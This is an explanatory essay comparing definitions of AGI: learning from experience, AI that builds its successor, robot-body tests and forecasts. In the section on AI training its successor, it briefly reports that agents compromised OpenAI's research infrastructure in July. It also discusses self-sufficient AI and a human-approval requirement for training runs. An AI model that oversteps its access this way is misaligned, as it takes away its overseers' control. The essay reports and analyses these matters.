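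The agent's rewards would also come from the world. In much current training, a person judges whether an answer looks good before anyone has tried it. Silver and Sutton think this limits performance, because an agent can't learn a strategy that its judges don't appreciate. To evaluate a cake recipe, for example, they would rather have people eat the cake and report whether it was tasty than have an expert assess the recipe.

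This position is much milder than a ban on human intervention. The person eating the cake supplies a reward, which Silver and Sutton count as experience. They note that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that some of that experience involves people. They also want users to set the goals. If a user asks to get fitter, a separate neural network would turn that goal into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the reward when the user was dissatisfied. A little human guidance could then direct a large amount of independent learning.

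The hard part is choosing the reward. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a personal blog post, objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain which observations should become rewards or which should take priority when two conflict. If the fitness user sprains an ankle, for example, more steps would still raise the reward even though the right advice is to rest, and the user may not complain until the ankle is worse. AlphaZero never faced this problem because the rules of chess define a win. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents like AlphaZero failed to move from closed problems with exact rewards to the open-ended problems of real life. Their proposal for closing that gap is plausible, but they present it as a sketch.

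### What the results of 2026 add

Silver and Sutton count adaptation by any means as learning, including a model's use of feedback still in its working text. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra learned from experience when it worked out the ARC-AGI-3 games. Models that could keep their earlier reasoning scored higher, which suggests that memory helped. But each game takes a person only minutes, so a high score is not evidence that the system would still have the skill a month later or could build on it in a different job.

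Robotics projects have made larger claims. One EU-funded project's own report on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, describes a robot "brain" that learns continually from feedback, without a language model or reinforcement learning. Its developers compared its success rate on a robot-arm task with that of an established system, the Action Chunking Transformer. The report is no more independent than Integral AI's announcement, but other researchers can at least check the comparison with an outside system.

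A proper test of continual learning would have to last longer and cover more than one task. A tester could give a system a month of unfamiliar work without help, then test its new skills and check a sample of its old ones for forgetting. Tarifi told Lee that one of his goals was learning without accidentally deleting earlier knowledge, so his company's model would be an obvious candidate. Ordinary chatbots could also be tested, with whatever notes and memory they normally keep. The tester would still have to decide whether a colleague's answer to a question counts as human intervention or as part of the job.

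## AI that trains its successor

In another sense, a system trains itself when it builds the model that replaces it. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the point where a model builds its successor fully autonomously. The builder could be a single model or all the AI systems inside a company working together. When OpenAI published two pieces on RSI on the same day in September 2026, Willison remarked that it seemed to be the company's "new AGI".

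Software has long been able to train its own replacement in a limited way. An email company can have software retrain its spam filter every night on the day's messages, test the new filter against the old one and install the better of the two. AlphaGo Zero did much the same with successive versions of its neural network. In both cases, people designed the method and the software only repeated it. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires the AI to do the designing as well. It would have to work out what is wrong with the current model, think of a remedy, write the code, run the experiments and judge whether the new model is good enough to use.

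### Recursive AI as a separate milestone

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, distinguishes AGI from "Recursive AI", which could do AI research and development without human input. The two are separate because the paper measures AGI by abilities that well-educated people frequently have, and leaves out "specialized economically valuable know-how". Training a leading AI model takes a great deal of such know-how, and hardly any well-educated adult could do it.

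A system could therefore score 100% on the ten abilities and still need years of experience before it was much help in an AI laboratory. Conversely, a system that is superb at AI research might lose marks because it can't follow a film or repeat a rhythm.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman set OpenAI the goals of having an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. The company defines an automated research intern as a system that people can direct to do "well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

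The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. An intern that completed one such task in ten would arguably meet it.

OpenAI's 2028 goal is an automated researcher that works "under human supervision", so the company could meet the goal in full without having built Recursive AI.

OpenAI's figures show that its staff use AI heavily. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of work by agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been below the human one. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But as eWeek points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It includes time agents spend on problems they fail to solve.

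Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of researchers' tasks, and found that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. Yet over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks lasting a few days. People probably intervene even more often on those, since OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

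An intervention could be a one-word correction or a complete change of approach, and the published figure doesn't distinguish them. The difference matters a great deal to an employer, but under a definition that excludes people altogether, either one disqualifies the system.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Agents wrote more research code, gave more technical help and monitored more training runs in August than in January, while high-level planning remained a very small fraction of their output. That fraction may understate their role in planning, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small chunks of text that models produce, and canceling an experiment takes far fewer tokens than programming one. But OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

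### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own work AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of Anthropic's work was at level 3 (AL3) or above in August 2026.

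| Automation level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or gives limited assistance | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | The whole task, with no person involved | None |

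Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% six months later. The rise is striking, but a scale with distinct levels can make progress look more sudden than it was. If Claude was just short of leading many tasks in February, a fairly small improvement could have moved all of them up a level.

Claude also did the rating. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level.

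A separate grader helps less than it might seem to, because two copies of a model can make the same mistake. Written records also give an incomplete picture of who did the work. If two researchers agree over lunch on what to try next, and Claude spends the afternoon trying it, the records will contain much more of Claude's contribution than of theirs. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

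To reach AL5, a system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. Current AI is still weak at the first step. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people supply the goal in engineering work but no longer need to supply the method, and Claude's judgement about which goals to choose still has large gaps. Anthropic describes this weakness in judgement as the gap between present AI and a system that could design its own successor.

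Recursive AI depends on the least automated task that the work can't do without, so an overall percentage is a poor guide to how close a company is to closing that gap. Suppose that building a model takes 100 tasks. AI does 99 of them alone, and a person does the last, choosing what the next model should be good at. The company is 99% automated, but its AI can't build a successor until somebody makes that choice.

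### How much faster does the work go?

AI can speed up a laboratory a great deal without replacing any of its staff, but making each researcher faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A ten-day project, for example, might consist of four days of programming, four days of waiting for experiments to run and two days of deciding what the results mean. If AI made the programming 12 times faster, those four days would shrink to a third of a day, and the project would take about 6.3 days, making it only about 1.6 times faster. Even instant programming would make the project only about 1.7 times faster.

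Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. It estimated that AI would have to raise productivity by roughly ten times as much as the company had observed before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate and guesses that progress would double once AI made researchers' work about five times faster. The disagreement is about how much of AI research resembles the days of waiting in the example.

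Newer evidence suggests a larger effect than Anthropic had found. METR spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

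METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, the processing power it uses to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It attributes around 80% of the acceleration to AI, but calls that estimate very uncertain.

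Those two estimates imply that AI alone had not quite doubled the pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. METR's central estimate is therefore just about compatible with Anthropic's earlier finding that AI had not doubled the pace, though it suggests that AI had come much closer to doing so than Anthropic's finding had suggested. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning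 threshold.

Infobae reports that METR itself gave two reasons to treat the doubling with caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. In May, METR had already criticized the sample size and questions of an earlier Anthropic staff survey.

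Anthropic's AI is still not recursive. METR found that research advanced mainly through people using AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a statement summarising the findings, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

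### Whether the process will sustain itself

If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, the process could in principle sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that these feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. METR's later findings don't overturn that judgement. A laboratory whose pace doubles once and then stays level has gained a lot from AI, but its progress does not keep accelerating. Comparing one period with another cannot show whether the pace will double again.

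Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would greatly slow progress over the next 12 months, but that it had changed its mind several times during the assessment and wasn't confident in the conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

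Before METR's results came out, Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, had put the chance of an AI successor built with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported in May 2026. By his estimates, if this has not happened by the earlier date, there is still about a 43% chance (30 out of the remaining 70) that it will happen by the later one. Clark's event is considerably harder than OpenAI's goal for March 2028, because OpenAI's automated researcher would have human supervisors, so OpenAI could meet its goal without Clark's event happening.

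### Would Recursive AI be AGI?

Defining AGI as recursive AI is attractive because it picks out an event with large consequences. If AI systems could improve their successors without waiting for people, progress might no longer depend on how many researchers a company could hire. But the definition would also cover a system that was good only at AI research. Such a system might be very bad at advising a divorcing couple or planning a school timetable, and few people would call it generally intelligent.

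AI research involves mathematics, programming, writing and a good deal of judgement, but so does running a hedge fund, and nobody defines AGI as the ability to run one. A better reason to single out AI research is that a recursive system could soon build a successor that was good at everything else. The successor would then be AGI, and the system that built it would have been an important step on the way. This might never happen if the system could only improve its successors at tasks with answers that a computer can check.

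A more practical problem is that human involvement in building a model is harder to verify than performance on the published ARC-AGI-3 games, which anyone can play, because the work happens inside a company. METR had what it called "unprecedented access" to Anthropic's data, but reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would risk giving competitors a road map. That concern is reasonable, and a company that had built Recursive AI would have even more reason to share it.

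Outsiders who can test only a company's public models can also underestimate an acceleration. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that developers should report how well their models predict text the models haven't seen, which would reveal less about a company's methods. On OpenAI's main dataset, the logarithm of this measure, where lower is better, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. If companies used the same text, outsiders could see from the figures how quickly the models were improving. They couldn't tell whether people or machines had made the improvements, so they couldn't use the figures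 to confirm that anyone had built Recursive AI.

A company might also choose to keep people in the process. OpenAI says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", and it paused part of its training for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure in July. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Imagine that one company requires a person to approve every training run, while a competitor with a weaker model requires no approval. If Recursive AI means that nobody takes part, the competitor could reach it first, and the company that requires approval would never reach it, however good its models became.

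Defining Recursive AI by what a system could do without people would fix this, but it would make the verification problem worse, since nobody would have seen the system do it. A test could give the system a small, sealed set of computers and ask it to build a better small model from start to finish. Independent judges could then compare the result with that of a human team given the same equipment and time. A pass would be real evidence, but only about small models, because leading models take far more computing power to train and a method that works well on a small model can fail on a large one.

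## Definitions that require a robot body

An AI system could train its own successors and still be unable to carry a cup of tea upstairs. Many definitions of AGI cover only cognitive work, so this inability would not disqualify the system. Others also require physical ability, and so keep part of the term's older meaning, which included work in mines, aircraft and kitchens.

### Four claims about bodies

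People who say AGI must have a body may be making any of four claims. Suppose a system has learned only from text and video and has never controlled anything. Engineers then connect it to a robot, and it cooks a good dinner in a stranger's kitchen.

- A body is part of what general intelligence is. If so, the system became an AGI only when the engineers connected it. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, list embodiment among the basic features of an AGI, though they accept a body in a virtual world.
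- A system needs a body to acquire general intelligence. If so, the dinner could never have happened. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, argue that only agents that live in the world and learn by interacting with it can truly understand it.
- Only physical tests can prove general intelligence. The system might have been an AGI for years, but nobody had good reason to believe it before the dinner. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, make a version of this claim, since they think that success in the real world would be the most convincing proof. They also argue that AGI cannot emerge without a body.
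- Physical work is simply among the tasks that count. A robot then matters for the same reason as a keyboard, because some jobs need one. Gubrud's definition of 1997 works this way.

These claims need different evidence. An experiment on how animals learn might show that a body helps a mind develop, but it can't settle whether cooking should count towards AGI. *Toward Embodied AGI* defines "embodied AGI" as the overlap between AGI and AI with a body, which leaves open whether AGI could exist without one.

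### Wozniak's coffee test

Steve Wozniak's coffee test, the simplest physical test of AGI, requires a machine to make coffee in a home it has never seen. The machine must find the kitchen, search the cupboards, tell coffee from cocoa, work out how to use an unfamiliar coffee maker, and notice if the water tank is empty. Most adults could do this without exceptional intelligence. Other physical tests also use ordinary tasks, such as the forecasting question that requires a robot to assemble a model car.

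A convincing test would need many homes. A robot that succeeded in 86% of homes would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20 homes it was tested in. To rule out a success rate below 99% with similar confidence, a tester would need about 300 homes without a failure.

To exclude robots that can only make coffee, the tester could keep the task secret until the robot is at the door. The robot might have to make coffee, change a duvet cover or find the source of a drip.

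### The Tong Test

Peng and colleagues propose having a computer generate the tasks. Their Tong test, named after the pronunciation of the Chinese character for "general", puts an AI agent in simulated rooms where objects obey physical laws and people can join in through virtual-reality headsets.

Each task is a pair of descriptions, T = (φ_initial, φ_target), of the world at the start and at the end. A description is a set of conditions:

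φ = {s : fᵢ(s) = tᵢ for i = 1, …, k}

Here s is a state of the simulated world, each fᵢ measures one feature of it, and tᵢ is the value that feature must have. If the task is to fill a cup, the amount of water in it might be zero at the start and 200 millilitres at the end. Any end state that meets this condition counts, however the water got there. A tester who also wants a dry floor has to add a condition for it.

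Some features are physical, such as where a set of keys is, and others are social and describe what somebody believes. Suppose a child moves her father's keys from a hook to a drawer while he is out. The physical state has changed, but he still believes the keys are on the hook. An agent could bring him the keys, which changes the physical state again, or tell him where they are, which changes the social state.

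The computer can produce endless tasks by varying the rooms, objects and conditions. Peng and colleagues think this is essential because no fixed number of tasks makes a system general. If 100 tasks are not enough, they argue, neither are 101, and so on. But the same reasoning would show that no number of grains of sand makes a heap. Endless tasks can also be very similar. A robot that can put a cup anywhere on a table can do infinitely many tasks, but they all consist of moving a cup. Peng and colleagues accept that testers could try only a limited sample of tasks, so the choice of sample matters, as it does in any other benchmark.

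The test measures five abilities: vision, language, reasoning, motor skills and learning. Each has five levels, based partly on the milestones psychologists use for infants. The test also measures values on five levels, from survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group. Cleaning a table might require level 2 in vision, level 3 in motor skills, level 3 in reasoning and level 2 in values. An agent gets six scores, one for each ability and one for values, and each score is the level of the hardest tasks it can complete in that area.

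To test values, the tester gives no instructions and watches what the agent does, such as whether it moves a cup that is dangerously near the edge of a table. Peng and colleagues want an AGI to set its own tasks, such as attending to a crying baby without being asked. But an agent that leaves the cup alone may not have seen it, may not know that cups break, or may assume that the owner wants it there. The ability scores could help rule out the first two explanations. Including values in the definition raises the same problem as Integral AI's safety criterion, since a selfish person can be very intelligent.

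Peng and colleagues allow for tests in real rooms but prefer a simulation, which is cheaper and can produce new scenes each time so that agents can't memorise them. If a model lacks one of the abilities, an adapter supplies it using standard software. A chatbot could therefore take the test with added software handling its vision and movement. This is practical, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a body is part of general intelligence, because the test would supply the body.

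The 2024 paper describes a design for the test but reports no scores for any system. Peng and colleagues had already built some supporting parts, including VRGym and VRKitchen, two virtual environments for training agents alongside people. They argue that the GPT models of the time were not AGI because the models were confined to language and did not set their own tasks, but they did not give the models the test.

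### Five levels of embodied AGI

In *Toward Embodied AGI*, Yequan Wang and Aixin Sun grade robots by the work they can do in the real world. They define embodied AGI as AI that has a body, interacts in a human-like way, and performs diverse, open-ended tasks as well as people do. They base their levels on the scale for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the robot can do | Comparable driving ability |
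|---|---|---|
| L1 | One well-defined task, such as grasping objects, even in unfamiliar surroundings | Controlling speed |
| L2 | Combinations of known skills, such as grasping something and then cutting it | Parking |
| L3 | Many different kinds of task, with quick reactions, but not reliably when a task is entirely new | Long motorway journeys while a person monitors |
| L4 | A broad range of tasks it has never seen | Most driving, with very little human help |
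| L5 | Almost anything people need in daily life, with human-like social understanding | All driving, with no human help |

Wang and Sun's examples show why they placed the robots of 2025 between L1 and L2. GraspVLA could grasp objects under different lighting and against different backgrounds, but it did nothing else. Helix, a more versatile system, approached L2 because it could break a complex instruction into steps. They thought Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model coped well with new surroundings but had not yet shown that it could handle very different kinds of work.

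The levels combine several requirements, which leads to some odd results. From L3 upwards a robot needs a full range of senses, including hearing, so a deaf robot that could do every household job would not reach L3. L5 also requires self-awareness, by which Wang and Sun mean that the robot understands its own identity, its continuity over time and its objectives. Self-awareness might help a robot live with a family, but it is unclear why a machine that could do all human work should need it to qualify.

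### Continuing civilisation without people

In December 2024 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a far more demanding physical standard. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* reports that he would call an AI system an AGI if, once loaded into a robot body, it could keep civilisation going by itself after all humans suddenly vanished. He thinks this distinguishes a self-sufficient form of life from a tool that constantly needs human input. Coinlive also reports that he admitted the definition is very hard to measure.

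Buterin's definition also includes physical work among the tasks that count. He gives the AI a body in his thought experiment and doesn't require it to have learned through one. The system from the stranger's kitchen could qualify if it could also run a power station, a mine and everything else it would need.

No individual person could meet this standard, since nobody can keep a civilisation going alone. The comparison is fairer if the AI may run as many copies of itself as there are people. The standard also depends on what "civilisation" includes. If it means only supplying electricity and running factories, the AI could meet it while letting hospitals and schools close. Somebody would have to decide how much science, law and music is enough if the definition includes them.

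Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposes a similar milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) but avoids calling it AGI, a term she thinks "practically begs to be watered down". She asks when a set of AI systems, with all the machinery they depend on, could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. In her account, robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To keep growing, the systems would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. They would also have to find substitutes when materials ran out, and perhaps prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

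The main difference is that Buterin's definition concerns what an AI could do if it had robot bodies, while Cotra's milestone also requires that somebody has built the robots and put the AI in charge of them. The table applies both, and the coffee test, to invented cases.

| Case | Coffee test | Buterin | Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot that can make coffee in any home and do nothing else | Yes | No | No |
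| An AI that does all desk work but can't control a robot | No | No | No |
| An AI that could run any machine, in a world with few robots | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialised systems that together run and renew everything AI depends on | No | Unclear | Yes |

In the third row, a shortage of robots would keep the milestone from being reached even though the AI could do everything asked of it. Cotra sees this dependence on deployment as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work quickly once AI is able to do it, so she thinks the gap between ability and deployment would be short. Anyone who expects a longer gap disagrees with her about the future, rather than about the meaning of a word. Her milestone also bears directly on the danger of an AI killing everyone, because an AI that did so before it was self-sufficient would shut itself down too.

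Nobody can test either standard directly. Cotra expects a confusing period in which people still do odd jobs in the chip and power industries and it is unclear whether AI could manage without them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she suggests counting how many people AI still depends on, and guesses that the number is currently in the tens of millions. Such a count would show progress long before it reached zero, and researchers could check parts of it, for instance by recording how long a mine or a power station can run with nobody on site.

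### Bad bodies or bad brains?

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra leans towards blaming the AI that controls them. Factories already make thousands of humanoids a year, possibly tens of thousands, and she thinks better AI could make them much more useful.

Timothy Lee puts more blame on the robots' bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a prototype robot, he says, might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He also mentions Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch. Six years earlier they seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't, although the company has grown a lot.

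The two also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, Timothy Lee thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on such work because it is profitable, or that AI will learn well enough to work it out by trial and error. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

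Their dispute affects what a physical definition of AGI measures. If Cotra is right, a robot that fails at housework usually fails because it doesn't understand what to do, so the failure is evidence about its intelligence. If Timothy Lee is right, the robot may fail only because of hardware limits, such as those of its fingers and battery.

### Does a mind need a body?

The most straightforward argument for requiring a body is usefulness. Tan and Jaiswal think that general-purpose robots are probably the most common application behind people's interest in AGI, and that a system without them would be much less useful. Peng and colleagues also want AGI to take part in daily life and industry. These are good reasons to build robots and to include physical work among the tasks, but they aren't evidence that a system without hands lacks intelligence.

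Another argument concerns grounding, the connection between words and the things they describe. Tan and Jaiswal point out that a sentence gives only one interpretation of reality. A caption such as "a person smiling" suggests happiness, but its writer could only guess at what the person felt. They also argue that any explanation of whether a banana is ripe enough to eat must eventually refer to somebody who ate a similar one without harm.

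That is probably true, but the speaker need not be the one who ate it. Most people know that death cap mushrooms are poisonous without having tried one, and an AI can also rely on what other people have learned by eating. The argument is also about systems that learn from language alone, and it is weaker against those that learn from images and video too.

Paolo and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment as evidence that learning requires action. The psychologists Held and Hein put pairs of kittens on a carousel. One kitten in each pair could move and control the carousel, while the other saw the same things but could only watch. Only the active kittens developed normal vision. This is strong evidence that kittens need to act in order to learn to see, but much weaker evidence about machines, which can already recognise objects in photographs without ever moving.

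Learning by acting may not require a robot. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra had to try things and observe the results using only a few simulated keys. Paolo and colleagues define embodiment very broadly. They include a router that learns from the traffic on a telephone network, and they regard the systems that choose posts on social media as closer to embodiment than chatbots are, because those systems learn from how users react. Tan and Jaiswal's definition also allows for a virtual environment. If embodiment is defined this broadly, the claim is that an AGI must learn from the consequences of its actions, which is close to what Silver and Sutton argue.

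Tan and Jaiswal make a better case for physical tests as proof. The real world is unpredictable, can't be paused and never repeats itself exactly, so they expect most discerning researchers to remain unconvinced until an AI has successfully controlled a robot for a long time in live, uncontrolled situations. But plenty of work at a computer is unpredictable too. Running a small company for a year, with late suppliers, angry customers and a tax inspection, would be a hard test of general intelligence that doesn't need a robot.

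The usual reply to arguments for requiring a body is that a person with severe paralysis is still generally intelligent. This is a strong objection to any definition that requires an individual to perform physical tasks, but it doesn't refute the claim that a mind needs a body to develop. Many people with paralysis once had full use of their bodies, and those who never did may still see, hear and feel. DeepMind's levels avoid the problem because they count physical skill as making a system more general but don't require it for AGI.

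Tan and Jaiswal anticipate the objection that motor control belongs to robotics rather than to AGI. They reply that one could exclude vision and language by the same reasoning, leaving only abstract planning. They add that even a plan must account for the body, since a robot can't choose a route without knowing whether it will fit under a doorway or the floor will hold it.

But a paralysed person can know all this and tell somebody else what to do. A variant of the coffee test could separate knowledge from dexterity in the same way, by having a person wear a camera and an earpiece and do exactly what the AI tells them to. The helper would have to avoid using their own common sense, which is harder than it sounds, but any failure would then be due to the AI's instructions rather than a lack of dexterity. Cotra and Timothy Lee discuss whole societies that might work like this.

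### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often struggle with tasks people find easy, and vice versa. The usual explanation is evolutionary. People inherit abilities to see, move and grasp that animals have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years. These skills feel easy because most of the processing in the brain is unconscious. Algebra is recent, so people do it slowly and deliberately, and the steps are easier to write down for a computer.

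A newer explanation is that AI has had far more text to learn from than recordings of movement. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of AI for robots, Kadam and Parsa (2026) note that robot datasets have historically been several orders of magnitude smaller than the internet data used to train language models. The gap is narrowing. Physical Intelligence trained an early model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has been awake that long before the age of two and a half. Toddlers can already do a good deal that robots can't, so a lack of hours may not be the whole problem. The robots may also be less efficient learners by Chollet's measure.

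The paradox is a rule of thumb with exceptions. Timothy Lee points out that dancing, which many people find hard, is fairly easy for robots. Picking up something fragile is harder for them, because it requires exactly the right amount of force.

### What robots could do in 2026

Many of the robots that come closest to general-purpose work run on vision-language-action models. Developers start with a model that has learned from images and text, then train it on recordings of robots performing tasks. The model receives camera images, an instruction and usually the positions of the robot's joints, and produces a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out some of them, then the model uses new camera images to produce the next sequence.

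*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Physical Intelligence published in April. The company trained it on failed attempts as well as good ones, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. When its researchers use the model, they ask for fast, high-quality performance without mistakes. The model can also receive a generated picture of what the scene should look like a few moments later, which helps when words are too vague.

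π0.7 could make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes without extra training for each job, about as well as earlier models that the company had specialised for one job each. This doesn't pass the coffee test, because espresso-making was in its training data and Wozniak's test requires a robot to find everything in an unfamiliar home. But Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, where it followed sequences of three to six instructions much more reliably than its predecessors.

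In the most impressive test, π0.7 had to fold a shirt with a pair of robot arms for which the company had no recordings of folding. The arms were longer and heavier than the ones in the training data, and π0.7 used a different grip that suited them better. Its progress matched that of ten expert operators, who had an average of 375 hours of experience with robots. They controlled the same arms remotely and were also folding a shirt with them for the first time. The comparison is fair to the software, but it is a low standard for a definition of AGI, since people fold shirts far more easily with their own hands.

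π0.7 still needed help with new kinds of task. To load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it first needed a person to talk it through the steps. The company could then use that coaching to train a version that worked alone. This is an easy way to teach a robot, but in Buterin's scenario there would be no people to do the coaching.

On Wang and Sun's scale, π0.7 arguably meets the description of L2 and goes a little beyond it, because it can combine skills in ways it hasn't practised. It falls short of L3, if only because it can't hear. Its inputs are pictures, joint positions and text.

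Success rates vary greatly with the task. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) tested π0.5 and a new system, Pigey, on a real robot. The first four rows of the table show those results, and the rest come from Kadam and Parsa.

| System | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Move a named object to a basket or plate | 95% |
| π0.5 | Find an object from a clue, such as what controls a cursor | 0% |
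| π0.5 | Find an object by comparison, such as the smallest | 0% |
| Pigey | All three kinds of task above | 100% |
| WholeBodyVLA | Move around and handle objects with a humanoid robot | 78.0% |
| Qwen-VLA | Handle objects in a simulation, the LIBERO benchmark | 97.9% |
| Qwen-VLA | Follow directions along a route, the RxR benchmark | 59.6% |

The π0.5 results are almost the reverse of Moravec's paradox. The robot put a computer mouse on a plate in five out of five attempts when told to move the mouse. When it had to identify the mouse as the thing that controls a cursor, it failed every time, although any chatbot can make that connection. Pigey succeeded every time, which supports Cotra's view that better AI models can get more out of existing robot bodies, at least when the task is only to pick something up. Ai and colleagues also found that π0.7 handled such indirect instructions much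 better than π0.5, so π0.5's failures already didn't reflect what the best robot models could do.

These percentages rest on small samples. Each task in the first four rows had only five trials, and a robot whose true success rate is 55% has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all five. Pigey's 60 successes out of 60 across the three categories are better evidence, though only for a dozen simple tasks. The LIBERO score also calls for caution, because Kadam and Parsa report that some models with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

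A high success rate per task is far from enough for unsupervised work. If failures are independent and the robot can't recover from them, a robot with WholeBodyVLA's 78% success rate would complete five tasks in a row only 29% of the time. At 95% per task, it would complete all 20 chores in a day 36% of the time. That might be good enough for a household where someone can step in when the robot fails. Under Buterin's and Cotra's standards, no people would be there to help, so the robots would also have to notice their failures, recover from them and repair one another for years.

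## How the definition changes the forecast

When one person expects AGI in 2027 and another expects it in 2050, they may disagree about how fast AI is improving, or they may be predicting different events. Forecasting questions help to tell these apart, because they come with resolution criteria, the written conditions under which a question counts as answered. In late October 2026 Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, gave September 2027 as the median date for the first "weakly general AI system" and November 2030 for the first "general AI system". (Forecasters collectively think the event is as likely to happen before the median date as after it.)

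### Two questions on Metaculus

Both questions date from 2020. The first was originally about AGI without qualification, as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* shows, and later became about "weakly general" AI. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has a copy of the second question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which sets out the stricter criteria.

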